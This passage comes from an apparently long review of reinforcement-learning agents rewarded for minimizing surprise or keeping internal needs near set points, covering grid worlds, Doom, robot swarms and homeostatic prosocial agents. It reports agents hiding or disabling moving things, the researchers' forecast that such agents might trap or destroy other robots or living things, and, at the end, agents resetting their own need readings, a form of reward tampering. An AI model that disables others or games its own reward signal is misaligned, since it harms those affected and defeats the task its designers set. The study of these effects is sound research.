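| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
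| Information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
| Random | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Oracle | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

The second table shows how much of the moving objects each agent saw.

| Agent | Particles visible, small grid | Particles visible, large grid | Time box visible | Monsters visible on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
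| IC2 | 66% | 46% | 67% | 0.94 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 94% | 50% | 88% | 1.16 |
| Niche creation | 46% | 0% | 1% | 0.75 |
| Certainty | 1% | 0% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Information gain | 55% | 23% | 54% | 1.15 |
| SMiRL | 27% | 9% | 20% | 0.89 |
| Empowerment | 46% | 0% | 22% | 0.86 |
| Random | 28% | 14% | 16% | 0.90 |
| Oracle | 91% | 46% | 96% | 0.80 |

IC2 was the only method to beat the random policy on all four measures of control. It killed as many monsters as the oracle and froze nearly as many particles on the small grid. On the large grid it fell well short of the oracle. It froze more than half of the particles there, but the entropy of their positions was 3.13, only slightly below the random policy's 3.40, while the oracle reached 1.02. This may be because the agent needed much of the episode to find the particles.

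### Hiding, watching and stopping

On the small grid, the random policy froze 61% of the particles by accident. The information-gain agent saw more than half of the particles there but froze none, so it had learned not to freeze them. In Doom, it turned until a monster was close, then swung the view back and forth around it and killed almost nothing. A frozen particle or a dead monster provides no more information. On the large grid, however, the agent froze about as many particles as the random policy did.

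Here SMiRL received observations, not the full state that Berseth and colleagues assumed, and Rhinehart and colleagues report that the agent often hid in the empty room. It froze 25% of the particles on the small grid, far fewer than the random policy did. But it saw about as many particles as the random policy, 27% against 28%, so the averages are better evidence that it left the particles alone than that it avoided seeing them. Three training runs might also have produced a mixture, with some agents hiding and others freezing particles.

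In Doom, the SMiRL agent killed about half as many monsters as the random policy. Berseth's group had found that SMiRL learned to shoot in DefendTheLine, another Doom map. The experiments differ in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the idea that an agent shoots less when looking away is a good alternative.

The results for niche creation are the hardest to reconcile with the theory. This reward measures surprise on beliefs about the world, and in the four-cell example it clearly favored stopping the object. But the trained agents scored lower than the random policy on all four measures of control, and on the large grid they never saw a particle. In Doom, the agent tended to shoot the monsters in view at the start, then alternated between turning left and right so that it kept looking at the area it had just cleared. It couldn't stand still because the game has no action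 for that.

One possible reason is that the model lost track of objects out of view, which would put the agent in the last column of the first table. The certainty agent's behavior also suggests this, because it was rewarded for knowing where things are but saw the particles on the small grid only 1% of the time. Another is that the niche-creation policy may never have explored enough to discover that freezing particles increases its reward. Rhinehart and colleagues favor something like this second explanation for Doom, where they think the bonus for uncertainty made the IC2 agent look for more monsters. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

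In the box world, plots of the rewards over the first 20 steps of a few episodes show that niche creation and IC2 both fell as the agent approached the box to pin it, then rose again once the box was trapped. Over a long enough episode, the gain outweighs the early loss, but a policy that stops approaching the box when the rewards fall never gets that gain. Knocking over shelves to reach the jumping object involves the same trade-off.

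The agent trained on niche creation plus information gain behaved much as the tie in the four-cell example suggests. It froze particles, but in Doom it watched the monsters and killed none, although the paper's summary of results describes it as shooting them. In the box world, it usually pinned the box without freezing it, controlling where the box could go but letting it bounce between the wall and the agent at every step. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that this movement gave the agent more information.

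The box figures warrant some caution because they evidently include many accidental captures. The random policy captured the box 54% of the time, and the niche-creation agent did so 39% of the time while almost never seeing it.

### Empowerment

The empowerment agent froze no particles on either grid, and its results in the other two worlds were close to the random policy's. One might have expected it to take control, because it maximizes empowerment, which is how much its actions can influence its own future observations.

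A likely reason is that empowerment rewards having an option more than using it. Suppose standing still and moving in each of the four directions would give the agent five different views. It can then convey log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, through its choice. If a moving particle is in view, tagging it would change its color, so the agent has a sixth possible result and the figure rises to log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Once the particle is frozen, tagging does nothing and the figure drops back to 2.32. By this calculation, the best place to be is next to a particle that the agent could freeze but hasn't. That fits the small grid, where the agent saw particles 46% of the time, but not the large one, where it never saw any.

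Rhinehart and colleagues draw a similar distinction between empowerment, which measures how much control an agent *could* have over its observations, and low state entropy, which measures how much control it *has* over the world. On these grids, the two aims led to opposite behavior toward the same particles.

### The warning about other robots and living things

Rhinehart and colleagues end by warning that if several robots in one place all used rewards like theirs, each would probably learn to "trap or disable the other robots" to get rid of its uncertainty about them. They add that without safeguards, an agent in an environment with living things might learn to "trap or destroy them", though it might hold back if it estimated that cooperating would better avoid future uncertainty.

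This is a forecast, and none of the experiments included a second robot or anything alive. To an IC2 agent, another robot is one more moving object, and the experiments show what the agent tends to do with moving objects. But the forecast also assumes that the agent's model represents the other robot, that the agent can disable it, and that the other robot doesn't prevent this.

The exception also depends on the reward. If the other robot agreed to follow a fixed route, an agent rewarded for certainty would have no incentive to interfere, because it could always predict where the robot was. Under niche creation or IC2, the robot's movements would still lower the agent's reward, since they keep changing the state of the world. The agent would have an incentive to leave the robot alone only if the robot prevented more change than it caused.

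Hugessen and colleagues' 2024 butterfly experiments test the simplest part of the forecast. Their surprise-minimizing agent did remove things that moved independently when it could. But the butterflies flew at random and couldn't learn, resist or cooperate. The agent also saw the whole field, so it couldn't ignore them. A proper test would put two learning agents in the same world, let each freeze the other, and give them somewhere quiet to go.

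### An opponent that learns

In Adversarial Surprise, a method Fickinger and colleagues introduced in 2021, two opposing policies learn while taking turns controlling one agent. The Control policy receives SMiRL's reward, computed on observations. The Explore policy receives the negative of Control's reward on the following turn. Explore is therefore not rewarded for surprise during its own turn, and does best by leaving the agent somewhere that is hard for Control to escape.

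The locked-door experiment uses a noisy room and a dark room, separated by a door whose position changes each episode. The agent starts in the noisy room. Control acts for 32 steps, then Explore for 32, then Control for another 32. Only the second half of each Control turn counts, so Control has 16 steps to reach somewhere quiet before counting begins.

Early in training, the agent wandered. Control then learned to find the door and enter the dark room, which a SMiRL agent could learn too. Explore responded by going back to the noisy room and standing as far from the door as it could, so that Control couldn't get back to the dark room before scoring started. Finally, Control learned to lock the door from inside on its first turn, making it harder for Explore to get the agent out.

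The lock is a way to hide, but it is also control-seeking behavior because it limits what another learner can do. As in the earlier leaky-room calculation, hiding is no longer enough once disturbances can reach the hiding place. The disturbance here came from a policy whose only purpose was to cause it, so the result doesn't show how Control would treat a neutral neighbor. Control also locked its own body in, and nobody else was there to be harmed.

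In a similar world, the agent could press a switch that stopped the lights from changing color. The SMiRL agent learned to press it about as often as the agent trained with Adversarial Surprise did. RND, the curiosity method, gave the agent no reason to press it. Neither did asymmetric self-play, in which one policy sets goals by reaching situations that a second policy must then reproduce. So plain surprise minimization doesn't always lead to hiding when the agent sees only part of its world. Learning to use a single switch may be easier than learning to chase five particles.

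Adversarial Surprise overtook SMiRL on this test when Fickinger and colleagues cleared the record of past observations after each pair of turns. They think this gives the agent a stronger reason to reduce entropy immediately. Suppose a light flashes red or blue at random for 48 steps, 24 times each, then stays red for 16. A model that counts all 64 steps, starting with one imaginary sighting of each color, gives red a probability of 41/66, or 0.69 bits of surprise. A model that started afresh when the light stopped changing gives it 17/18, or 0.08 bits. With the shorter memory, stopping the light from changing lowers the agent's surprise much sooner.

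### Forced exploration

Fickinger and colleagues also prove that the game makes the agent explore, under certain assumptions. Their argument starts from the identity that observation entropy equals state entropy plus average noise, and then takes three steps:

1. From any state, Control can reach a dark room, meaning a state with the least possible noise, by the end of its turn.
2. The noise at the end of Control's turn is therefore always the same, so Explore can't gain by leaving the agent in front of a noisy television.
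3. Explore can raise observation entropy only by varying which dark room the agent ends up in, and every state is within one turn of some dark room.

If both policies play perfectly, the agent comes within one turn of every state. The proof assumes that Explore can freely choose where Control's turn begins, and the locked door restricts that choice. The guarantee would fail if Control found a way to shut Explore in permanently. The theorem is a good reason to expect exploration in worlds where the agent can reverse everything it does.

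In grid worlds with four rooms, some with flashing lights, the agent trained with Adversarial Surprise eventually visited all four, and visited more rooms per episode than agents trained with RND, asymmetric self-play or SMiRL. In Doom's TakeCover map, it reached every position along the line it could move on within the first 1,000 training steps, while RND missed both ends and SMiRL missed the right one. The Adversarial Surprise agent also scored higher than the other methods in three of four Atari games, with no access to the score during training.

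Fickinger and colleagues ran six seeds for each method and compared only the top three as a measure of the best case, so the scores overstate how well every method typically does. SMiRL's best Atari game was Freeway, which they attribute to minimizing entropy there being close to avoiding the cars. Hugessen's group later trained a surprise-minimizing agent on the same game and it scored zero. The two groups used different learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, and it isn't clear which difference in their set-ups explains the gap. The discrepancy suggests that results on a single game with this reward are fragile.

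Hugessen and colleagues say that the adversarial game is prone to unstable training, but they didn't include it in their comparisons. Zhao and colleagues also consider such games hard to train, but they tested this one on their 12 robot tasks. They trained each of the two policies for 2 million steps, so together the policies had twice as much training as each of the other methods. Neither policy came close to the best methods on the walker or the four-legged robot, though the Control policy scored highest of all methods on one of the arm tasks.

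The two policies were about equally useful as starting points for learning the tasks. Control, which was rewarded for avoiding surprise, scored slightly higher than Explore on 10 of the 12, mostly by less than the margin of error. These simulated robots move in worlds with no outside disturbance, where an agent that only minimizes surprise can stay still. Control couldn't do that, because Explore kept putting the robot into new positions.

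## Robot swarms rewarded for predicting their own sensors

Nearly every agent described so far was alone in its environment, apart from scripted monsters and bouncing objects. In a robot swarm, much of what each robot senses is other robots. In 2014 the roboticist Heiko Hamann began evolving swarms rewarded only for predicting their own sensor readings. He later developed the method with Tanja Katharina Kaiser at the University of Lübeck, under the name "minimize surprise".

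The method appeals to engineers because nobody has to write a reward for a specific task. Kaiser (2022), in *The Predicting Swarm*, describes a designer who wants robots to avoid obstacles and rewards them for every time step without a collision. Evolution will most likely produce a robot that stands still. A reward for prediction can lead to the same result, so Kaiser and Hamann had to choose the robots' actions, sensors and surroundings carefully to get more interesting behavior.

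### Two networks and one score

Each robot carries two small neural networks. The actor receives the current sensor readings and the robot's last action, and chooses the next action. The predictor receives the readings and the chosen action, and predicts the readings at the next time step. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies the better candidates with random changes, adjusts both networks as a pair. A pair's score is

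F = average of (1 − |p − s|)

where p is the predicted value of a sensor and s is its actual value, and the average runs over all robots, sensors and time steps. A robot that predicts 12 of its 14 on-off sensors correctly scores 12/14, or 0.86, for that step.

Only the predictions count, so evolution selects behavior indirectly. An actor survives if it keeps producing situations that its partner predicts well.

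This score is cruder than surprise. A wrong prediction loses at most one point, whereas a confident mistake can add any number of bits of surprise. But a sensor that never changes is ideal under both measures, so they push behavior in the same direction. The score depends only on the next reading of the robot's own sensors. In the four-cell example, that measure made hiding from the jumping object better than stopping it, as long as the hiding place was quiet.

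The networks' weights stay fixed during a trial, so the predictor, unlike SMiRL's model, isn't refit to recent experience. A robot that evolved to predict empty cells around it keeps predicting them even when other robots surround it. The robots thus start with built-in expectations, much as Friston says animals do, but nobody chose these expectations, and evolution favors whichever ones the robots can most easily fulfill.

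### Clusters, lines and scattered robots

*Evolving Prediction Machines* describes the first version, in which Hamann put 20 simulated agents on a ring. Agents could keep going or turn around but not stop, and they could pass through one another. Each agent had four on-off sensors that detected nearby agents on either side. Hamann ran evolution 200 times for each of ten ring lengths and found four kinds of behavior: agents spread out, gathered in groups, traveled as a flock, or kept moving without reacting to one another.

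Swarms predicted their sensors most accurately at the highest and lowest densities. The median swarm predicted 92% of readings correctly on the shortest ring, where most sensors were always on, and 91% on the longest, where most were always off. On a ring of medium length, where neighbors came and went, it predicted 83.3% correctly.

Swarms can develop more behaviors when robots block each other's movement. Kaiser and Hamann (2019), in *Engineered Self-Organization for Resilient Robot Self-Assembly with Minimal Surprise*, placed 100 simulated robots on a square grid whose edges wrap around. At each step a robot either turned 90 degrees or moved one cell forward, unless another robot occupied that cell. It sensed 14 cells, reaching two cells ahead and behind and one to each side. They ran evolution 50 times on a 15-by-15 grid, where the robots filled 44% of the cells, and 50 times on a 20-by-20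 grid, where they filled 25%. A program then labeled the final arrangement in each run.

| Arrangement | Dense grid, share of runs | Sparse grid, share of runs | How the robots stay put |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters | 44% | 6% | Neighbors block them |
| Lines of three or more | 20% | 25% | Neighbors block them |
| Connected clusters | 16% | 0% | Neighbors block them |
| One large cluster | 12% | 0% | Neighbors block them |
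| Triangular lattice | 6% | 0% | They turn on the spot |
| Pairs | 2% | 27% | Neighbors block them |
| Scattered at random | 0% | 42% | They turn on the spot |

Kaiser and Hamann left out the option of standing still, because robots that simply stopped would have been uninteresting. The robots evolved two other ways to stay in place. Scattered robots mostly turned on the spot, while robots in lines drove into their neighbors. On the sparse grid, robots in lines tried to move forward on 97% of the steps near the end of a run but succeeded on fewer than 2%. The robots at the two ends of a line face inward, so they hold the rest in place and are held in place themselves.

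These arrangements improved the robots' predictions more on the dense grid, where they could not get away from one another, than on the sparse grid. If the robots had stayed scattered at random over the sparse grid, about a quarter of the cells around each one would have been full, and a network that always predicted empty cells would have been right 75% of the time. The evolved swarms reached a median of 80%. On the dense grid, the same two figures are 56% and 71%.

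The labels are also loose, because the program names each run after the pattern it most resembles, even when most robots are doing something else. In the runs labeled as lines on the dense grid, only about half of the robots were in lines, and in the single run labeled as pairs, 30% were in pairs.

*Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (Kaiser and Hamann, 2022) compared evolved swarms with swarms whose networks had random weights, on 20 grid sizes. Clusters were most common with the random networks, probably because robots that drive forward in a crowd soon get stuck. Lines and pairs were most common after evolution, so they are better evidence than clusters that the reward shaped behavior.

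### Density, sensors and noise

These swarms behaved in ways that resemble both hiding and taking control. Scattering resembles hiding because each robot tries to keep the others out of its sensors' range, while forming lines and clusters resembles control because the robots stop their neighbors from moving. Robots ended up blocking one another in 94% of runs on the dense grid and 58% on the sparse grid, where they had more room and scattered more often.

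Changing the sensors while keeping the same reward and bodies had a similar effect. Kaiser and Hamann tried three sensor layouts in 2019, with 20 runs each. On the sparse grid, robots that sensed only the eight cells around them scattered at random in 75% of runs, formed a regular pattern of squares in 15%, and never formed lines. Robots that sensed only six cells in front formed lines in 65% of runs and pairs in 35%. The 14-cell layout gave a mixture.

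Geometry probably explains much of this. One hundred robots fit exactly on a 20 by 20 grid if they occupy every second cell in each direction, which leaves the eight cells around each robot empty. With the 14-cell layout, the robots can't all stay out of one another's view. A robot that sees only what is ahead and has driven up against a neighbor has a nearly constant view, whatever happens behind it.

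Controllers evolved on a crowded grid can keep robots grouping on sparser grids. In experiments published in 2022, Kaiser and Hamann took the best controller from each of 50 runs on a 16 by 16 grid and tested it on other grids. Half of the controllers formed the same kind of pattern on grids up to 30 by 30, where there are nine cells per robot. The others often left the robots scattered there. On the sparser grids, the transferred controllers predicted their sensors less accurately than controllers evolved for those grids, so some robots kept grouping although a different behavior would have scored better. An evolved controller repeats what worked in its original setting rather than working out which behavior minimizes surprise in the new one.

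With noisy sensors, the robots more often settled into the arrangements that were hardest to disrupt. When 15% of the sensor readings were wrong, all 20 runs on the sparse grid ended with scattered robots, compared with 40% of runs without noise. On the dense grid, the share of runs that formed a single large cluster rose from 10% to 50%. One false reading can make a robot turn out of a line and break it, but a robot wedged in the middle of a cluster can't move.

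The swarm could also repair its lines, although each robot sensed only its own surroundings. In one run, 82% of the robots ended up in lines. Kaiser and Hamann removed 12 robots from one area, which lowered the share to 69%, and after 500 more steps it was back to about 80%. When they instead moved the robots from that area to random places elsewhere, the share fell to about half and then recovered to 84% on average.

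### Choosing the predictions in advance

A designer can steer a swarm by fixing some of the network's predictions. Kaiser and Hamann wanted the robots to form lines, so they made the network always predict robots in the two cells ahead and the two cells behind, and let evolution set the other ten predictions. The share of runs that produced lines rose from 20% to 36% on the dense grid and from 25% to 90% on the sparse one. When they also fixed the other ten predictions to "empty", every run on both grids produced lines.

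Fixing the predictions in advance can also make robots group together. In 2020, Kaiser and Hamann, in *Evolution of Diverse Swarm Behaviors with Minimal Surprise*, fixed every sensor prediction to "full", and all 50 runs on each grid produced some kind of cluster. On the dense grid, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of an ordinary genetic algorithm that rewarded robots for being close to the center of the swarm.

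When every output is fixed, the outputs are no longer predictions but a target, like a thermostat's 20°C setting, and the score measures how close the robots come to it. Friston's preferred distribution works the same way. Fixing only some of the outputs falls between setting a goal and rewarding whatever is easy to predict, and the results shifted accordingly.

Hamann's group also tried the opposite adjustment. *Evolving Collective Behaviors With Diverse But Predictable Sensor States* (2015) argues that the drive to predict well should be complemented by curiosity, and it adds a reward for agents that visit different sensor states. MOSS and the surprise-adaptive agent later combined the two aims in other ways.

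### Blocks and boxes

Robots that arrange themselves change one another's surroundings, and some swarms also rearranged objects. In *Self-Organized Construction by Minimal Surprise*, Kaiser and Hamann (2024) placed simulated robots on a wraparound grid with blocks they could push. The robots evolved to push the blocks into structures that made their world more predictable, both when evolution chose the predictions and when the designers fixed them.

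Unlike a butterfly or a monster, a block never moves by itself. It can surprise a robot only when the robot's movement, or another robot, brings the two together. The robots therefore have no independent disturbance to suppress. Pushing blocks into order just removes irregularities from their path.

The hardware experiments used the Thymio II, a small two-wheeled robot with seven infrared sensors for detecting obstacles and two that face the ground. Kaiser and Hamann first ran realistic simulations of ten robots in square arenas from 0.7 to 1.5 meters across, with 20 runs for each size. Most evolved swarms either stood still or spun on the spot. A safety program stopped any robot that came too close to another or drove toward the edge of the arena, and evolved swarms relied on it to stop moving. In some swarms, the robots drove to different parts of the edge, where the safety program held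 them in place and their sensor readings no longer changed.

Kaiser, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *An Innate Motivation to Tidy Your Room*, reported the first tests on real robots, in what they call an area-cleaning scenario. In the setup detailed by Kaiser and Hamann (2022), four robots drove around an arena of 2.2 by 2.9 meters strewn with wooden cubes 2.5 centimeters wide, about 220 per square meter. Each robot had a small onboard computer and a LEGO bulldozer blade with a sensor that measured how hard it was pushing.

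The networks evolved on the robots themselves. A fifth robot outside the arena sent the same pair of networks to all four, which tested it for ten seconds and sent back their scores. The fifth robot then kept the better of the old pair and the new one, changed it at random and sent it out again. After 350 trials, or about 65 minutes, the best pair predicted a median of 91% of sensor values correctly. In simulation, with 1,000 trials, the median was at least 97%, while random networks reached at most 58%.

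The team made five runs and lost one to connection errors. In three of the remaining four, the robots ended up driving in circles on floor they had cleared of cubes early in the run. In the fourth, they drove backward. Simulated robots mostly circled too, but in a few runs they kept pushing cubes around the arena and left them in small clusters.

Physical robots cleared cubes from the floor without being rewarded for it, but this is control of their surroundings only in a modest sense. The cubes were too low for the infrared sensors, so a robot could detect one only by pushing it. Each trial started where the last had ended, so floor that early, clumsy candidates had cleared stayed clear for later ones. A robot circling in an empty patch sensed almost nothing, which was easy to predict. Evolution may have selected only the circling, and the clearing may have been left over from earlier trials.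 Putting the cubes back before every trial would show whether the robots still learned to clear them.

The hardware limited the experiments throughout. Battery life restricted the number of trials, and Kaiser and Hamann capped the robots' speed to reduce wear on the motors. To match the real robots' behavior, they had to give the simulated cubes a fifth of the weight of the real ones. The ground sensors are at the front, so a robot driving backward detected the edge of the arena only when it was almost completely outside it. The team therefore added walls, stopped robots that had reversed for nine seconds, and sometimes had to send one back by hand. Robots also turned away when pushing more than about ten cubes. Both these rules and the reward for prediction shaped the final behavior.

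### Flocks with an expected distance

Animals in groups also face surroundings made up largely of each other. *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (Heins, Millidge, Friston and colleagues, 2024) uses active inference to model schools of fish and flocks of birds as surprise minimizers. Older models give each animal explicit rules, such as moving toward distant neighbors and away from close ones. In the 2024 model, each animal has only an expectation about how far away its neighbors should be.

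Attraction and repulsion between agents both follow from one expectation about distance. An agent tracks the average distance to its neighbors in four sectors of its field of view, and its model predicts that this distance will drift toward a set value, 1 unit by default. Suppose the neighbors are 3 units away and the model predicts that the gap will shrink by 1 unit per second. If the gap stays the same, the agent has a prediction error, which it reduces by turning toward them. If the neighbors are only half a unit away, the model predicts that the gap will grow, and the agent turns away.

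Simulated groups of 50 agents traveled together in one direction or circled a common center, as schools of fish do. The pattern depended partly on how much precision the agents' model assigned to their senses. Heins and colleagues ran 500 trials for each setting and averaged only those in which the group held together. Groups broke up more often when the assigned precision was very low or very high.

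The expectation about distance plays the same role for these agents as the fixed predictions did for Kaiser and Hamann's robots. Hamann's agents on the ring evolved to gather or spread out depending on density, but here the designers specified that being near others was unsurprising. The agents could also learn during a run how smoothly their sensory noise varies, but their preferred distance did not change. Heins and colleagues call the results a proof of concept and propose fitting the model to the movements of real animals, which would test whether animals have such expectations.

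### One controller for the whole swarm

When many surprise minimizers share a world, each one's surprise comes mainly from the others, whose behavior can also reduce it. A robot can predict its neighbors if they stay out of range, stay still or follow a pattern, and they can predict it under the same conditions. Kaiser and Hamann suggest that this mutual dependence is why their robots do more than sit in the equivalent of a dark room.

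Cooperation was built into their swarms, however. All the robots in a trial run the same pair of networks, and the score is an average over the whole swarm. Suppose a robot could push against a neighbor and raise its own correct predictions from 10 to 13 out of 14, while lowering the neighbor's from 10 to 5. Its individual score would rise from 71% to 93%, but the shared score would fall from 20 out of 28 to 18, so evolution would tend to discard the behavior. The neighbor, running the same networks, could also do the same thing back. These experiments therefore can't test Rhinehart and colleagues' warning that robots with such rewards might trap or disable one another.

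The swarm experiments show that a shared score protects only predictability. A robot stuck in a line can hardly move, but its sensors barely change, so it scores well. Under this reward, robots that hold each other still count as cooperating perfectly. If the robots had also needed to recharge, the same line might have kept all of them from doing so, and this would have affected the score only through their sensor readings.

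Surprise minimizers with separate interests have been studied more in theory than in experiments. In *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization*, Hartwig and Peters (2021) extend the free energy principle to several agents and argue that, depending on the context, such agents cooperate, agree on social rules or do neither. A rule such as keeping to the right in a corridor is enough for an agent whose only goal is good prediction, because it makes everyone easier to predict and still lets them walk freely.

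In one case of the flock model, Heins and colleagues made some members of a group of 30 also expect their distance to a target to shrink to zero. The rest had no information about the target. The whole group reached the target more often as the number of informed members rose, provided that agents gave their neighbors' positions neither too much weight nor too little. The informed agents moved to fulfill their own expectation, without aiming to lead, and the others followed because they expected to stay close.

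## Agents that keep internal variables near a set point

Agents trained by homeostatic reinforcement learning have internal variables, such as energy or body temperature, with fixed set points, and earn reward for bringing the variables closer to them. Like a thermostat's setting, these set points don't change when the variables stay far from them for a long time. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin introduced the theory in 2011 to explain what makes an outcome rewarding for an animal, which ordinary reinforcement learning leaves to the designer.

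### Drive and reward

The theory summarizes the state of the body in one number, the drive, which grows as the internal variables move away from their set points. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula with adjustable exponents. In the simplest version, the drive is the straight-line distance

d = √[(h₁\* − h₁)² + (h₂\* − h₂)² + …]

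where h₁ and h₂ are the current values and h₁\* and h₂\* the set points. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food, so its drive is 5. Drinking 3 units of water lowers the drive to 4 and earns a reward of 1. The same drink earns 3 if the animal is thirsty but not hungry. If it is neither, the drink earns −3, because it takes the animal past its set point for water.

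The formula also makes the hungry, thirsty animal averse to risk. It gives a reward of 0.73 for a guaranteed 1.5 units of water, but only 0.5 on average for an even chance of 3 units or nothing. Yoshida and colleagues argue that real animals show the same aversion to risk and the same interference between needs.

Maximizing this reward turns out to be the same as minimizing deviation from the set point. Let d₀ be the drive at the start, d₁ the drive after one step, and so on, and let γ be the discount factor. The total discounted reward is

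R = (d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + …

Each drive after the first appears twice. For example, d₁ appears once with a weight of −1 and once with a weight of γ, which leaves −(1 − γ)d₁. Collecting the terms gives

R = d₀ − (1 − γ)S, where S = d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …

S is the discounted sum of all later deviations. The agent can't change d₀, so the policy with the highest R has the lowest S. The table shows this for a house at 14°C with a set point of 20°C and γ = 0.9, where the drive is the number of degrees away from 20.

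| Heating | Drive after each step | Total deviation S | Total reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong heater | 3, 0 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Weak heater | 5, 3, 0 | 7.7 | 5.23 |
| No heater | 6, 6, 6, … | 60 | 0 |

The equivalence requires discounting. With γ = 1, both heaters would earn a total reward of 6, because the rewards along any route to the set point add up to the starting drive. Discounting also penalizes an agent for letting the house cool in order to warm it again. Losing 3 degrees and regaining them at the next step earns −3 + 0.9 × 3 = −0.3.

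An agent that minimizes total deviation may accept some deviation now to avoid more later. Suppose an animal is at its set point, a cold shock is about to lower its temperature by 2 degrees, and the drive is the square of the deviation. If the animal does nothing, its drive after the shock is 4. If it first warms itself by 1 degree, its drive is 1 before the shock and 1 after, for a total of 2. In simulations that Keramati and Gutkin published in 2014, a bell rang before each cold spell. The simulated animal was consistently too cold at first, but it learned to start shivering at the bell.

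### When low drive means low surprise

If an agent has a fixed model of where its internal variables should be, its drive can be defined as the surprise of their current values under that model. SMiRL rewards an agent for low surprise at every step, while a homeostatic agent is rewarded for each fall in surprise. Because maximizing the homeostatic reward is equivalent to minimizing deviation from the set point, the two rewards rank the routes to the set point in the same order when the model is fixed.

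*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person under a shower that is too hot. The person knows exactly why the water feels hot but still reaches for the tap, because their expectation of a comfortable shower stays fixed. SMiRL's model would adapt to the hot water instead.

SMiRL's model describes the whole state of the world, so a butterfly's flight lowers the agent's reward. A homeostatic agent has no reason to catch butterflies unless they affect its energy or temperature. But as Yoshida and colleagues point out, a homeostatic agent's actions mostly change the outside world and regulate its internal variables only indirectly, for instance by taking it to food. How much it interferes with its surroundings therefore depends on how much they disturb those variables and on which actions would correct the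 disturbances.

A set point can also apply to a variable unrelated to a body, such as total reward. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) treats homeostatic regulation as keeping an agent's total reward near a target. The agent receives a running record of the reward it has collected, since the right action depends on how far it is from the target. After training on the Atari game Pong, a single agent could finish with various scores that the researchers specified in advance, whereas an ordinary agent would try to win by as much as possible.

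### Feeding a partner

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tests when a homeostatic agent will help another. Its simplest environment is modeled on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has all the food and at each step either eats or passes food to its partner, which can't act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

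The possessor's drive is the surprise of its energy level under a fixed distribution that gives high energy a probability of 0.95 and low energy 0.05. High energy therefore carries 0.07 bits of drive and low energy 4.32 bits. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor:

- **None:** it receives only its own energy level, and its drive depends only on that.
- **Cognitive:** it also sees the partner's energy, but its drive is still its own.
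- **Affective:** it can't see the partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive is added to its own.
- **Full:** it sees the partner's energy, and half of the partner's drive is added to its own.

If a possessor with high energy passes the food to a partner with low energy instead of eating it, the possessor runs a 10% risk of dropping to low energy, which raises its expected drive by 0.42 bits. When it has only its own drive to reduce, passing the food has no benefit, so it eats. With coupling, passing the food also removes half of the partner's extra 4.25 bits of drive, or 2.12 bits, which outweighs the 0.42-bit increase.

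The trained agents behaved accordingly in 20 runs of each version. The uncoupled possessor rarely passed food, and seeing the partner's energy made no real difference. Both coupled versions kept the pair alive for long episodes. The affective possessor passed food very often because it couldn't tell when the partner needed it, while the full version was better at passing food when the partner's energy was low.

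The same pattern held in two worlds where agents had to move. In a corridor with five positions, the possessor had to fetch food at one end and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. In an open field, both agents could roam, but random accidents sometimes left one too weak to move. In one recorded episode, a coupled agent collected food and brought it to its partner, which couldn't move. Agents without coupling didn't learn to help in either world.

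Real animals can't read each other's energy levels directly, so Yoshida and Man also gave each agent an outward expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed network computes from its energy. The possessor learned to read expressions by practicing on its own, then applied this skill to the partner. The table shows how many steps the pair survived in the corridor.

| Possessor | With a trained reader | With an untrained reader |
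|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |

An agent in the corridor loses 0.003 units of energy per step and dies when its energy falls 1 unit below its set point, so a partner that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps. The cognitive possessor therefore did about as well as one that ignored its partner. In the last column, coupled possessors often fed the partner even when the reader was random and its estimate of the partner's energy meant little. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and say it needs more analysis.

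All of these agents regulated energy by delivering food, but they had no other option, because none of their actions could change an energy reading without changing the energy itself. The experiment with expressions would be a good place to add such an action, because there the possessor's drive depends on how the partner looks. If the possessor could change the partner's expression directly, that might be easier than fetching food.

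The uncoupled agents were indifferent to their partners. They let a partner starve because its energy didn't enter their drive, and they had no reason to harm it because it couldn't take their food. A harder test would have two homeostatic agents compete for the same food.

### Resetting the needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, November 2026) reports on homeostatic agents that could change the reading itself. The agents had to solve two grid puzzles. In DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to reach a ball using a key.

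Each agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, grew a little at every step and fell when the agent did the corresponding action. The set point was zero for all three. The agent earned reward for solving the puzzle and for reducing its drive, which was the sum of the squared needs and started at 0.75.

Some agents could also use an action that instantly set all three needs to zero. This is an example of wireheading, which means acting on one's own reward signal instead of on the task it stands for. The reset looks almost harmless because the total reward from the needs can never exceed the starting drive. The first reset gives a reward of up to 0.75. If the needs then grow by 1/160 per step, they reach about 0.06 each after ten steps, and a second reset gives about 0.01, which only restores what the agent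 lost as the needs grew.

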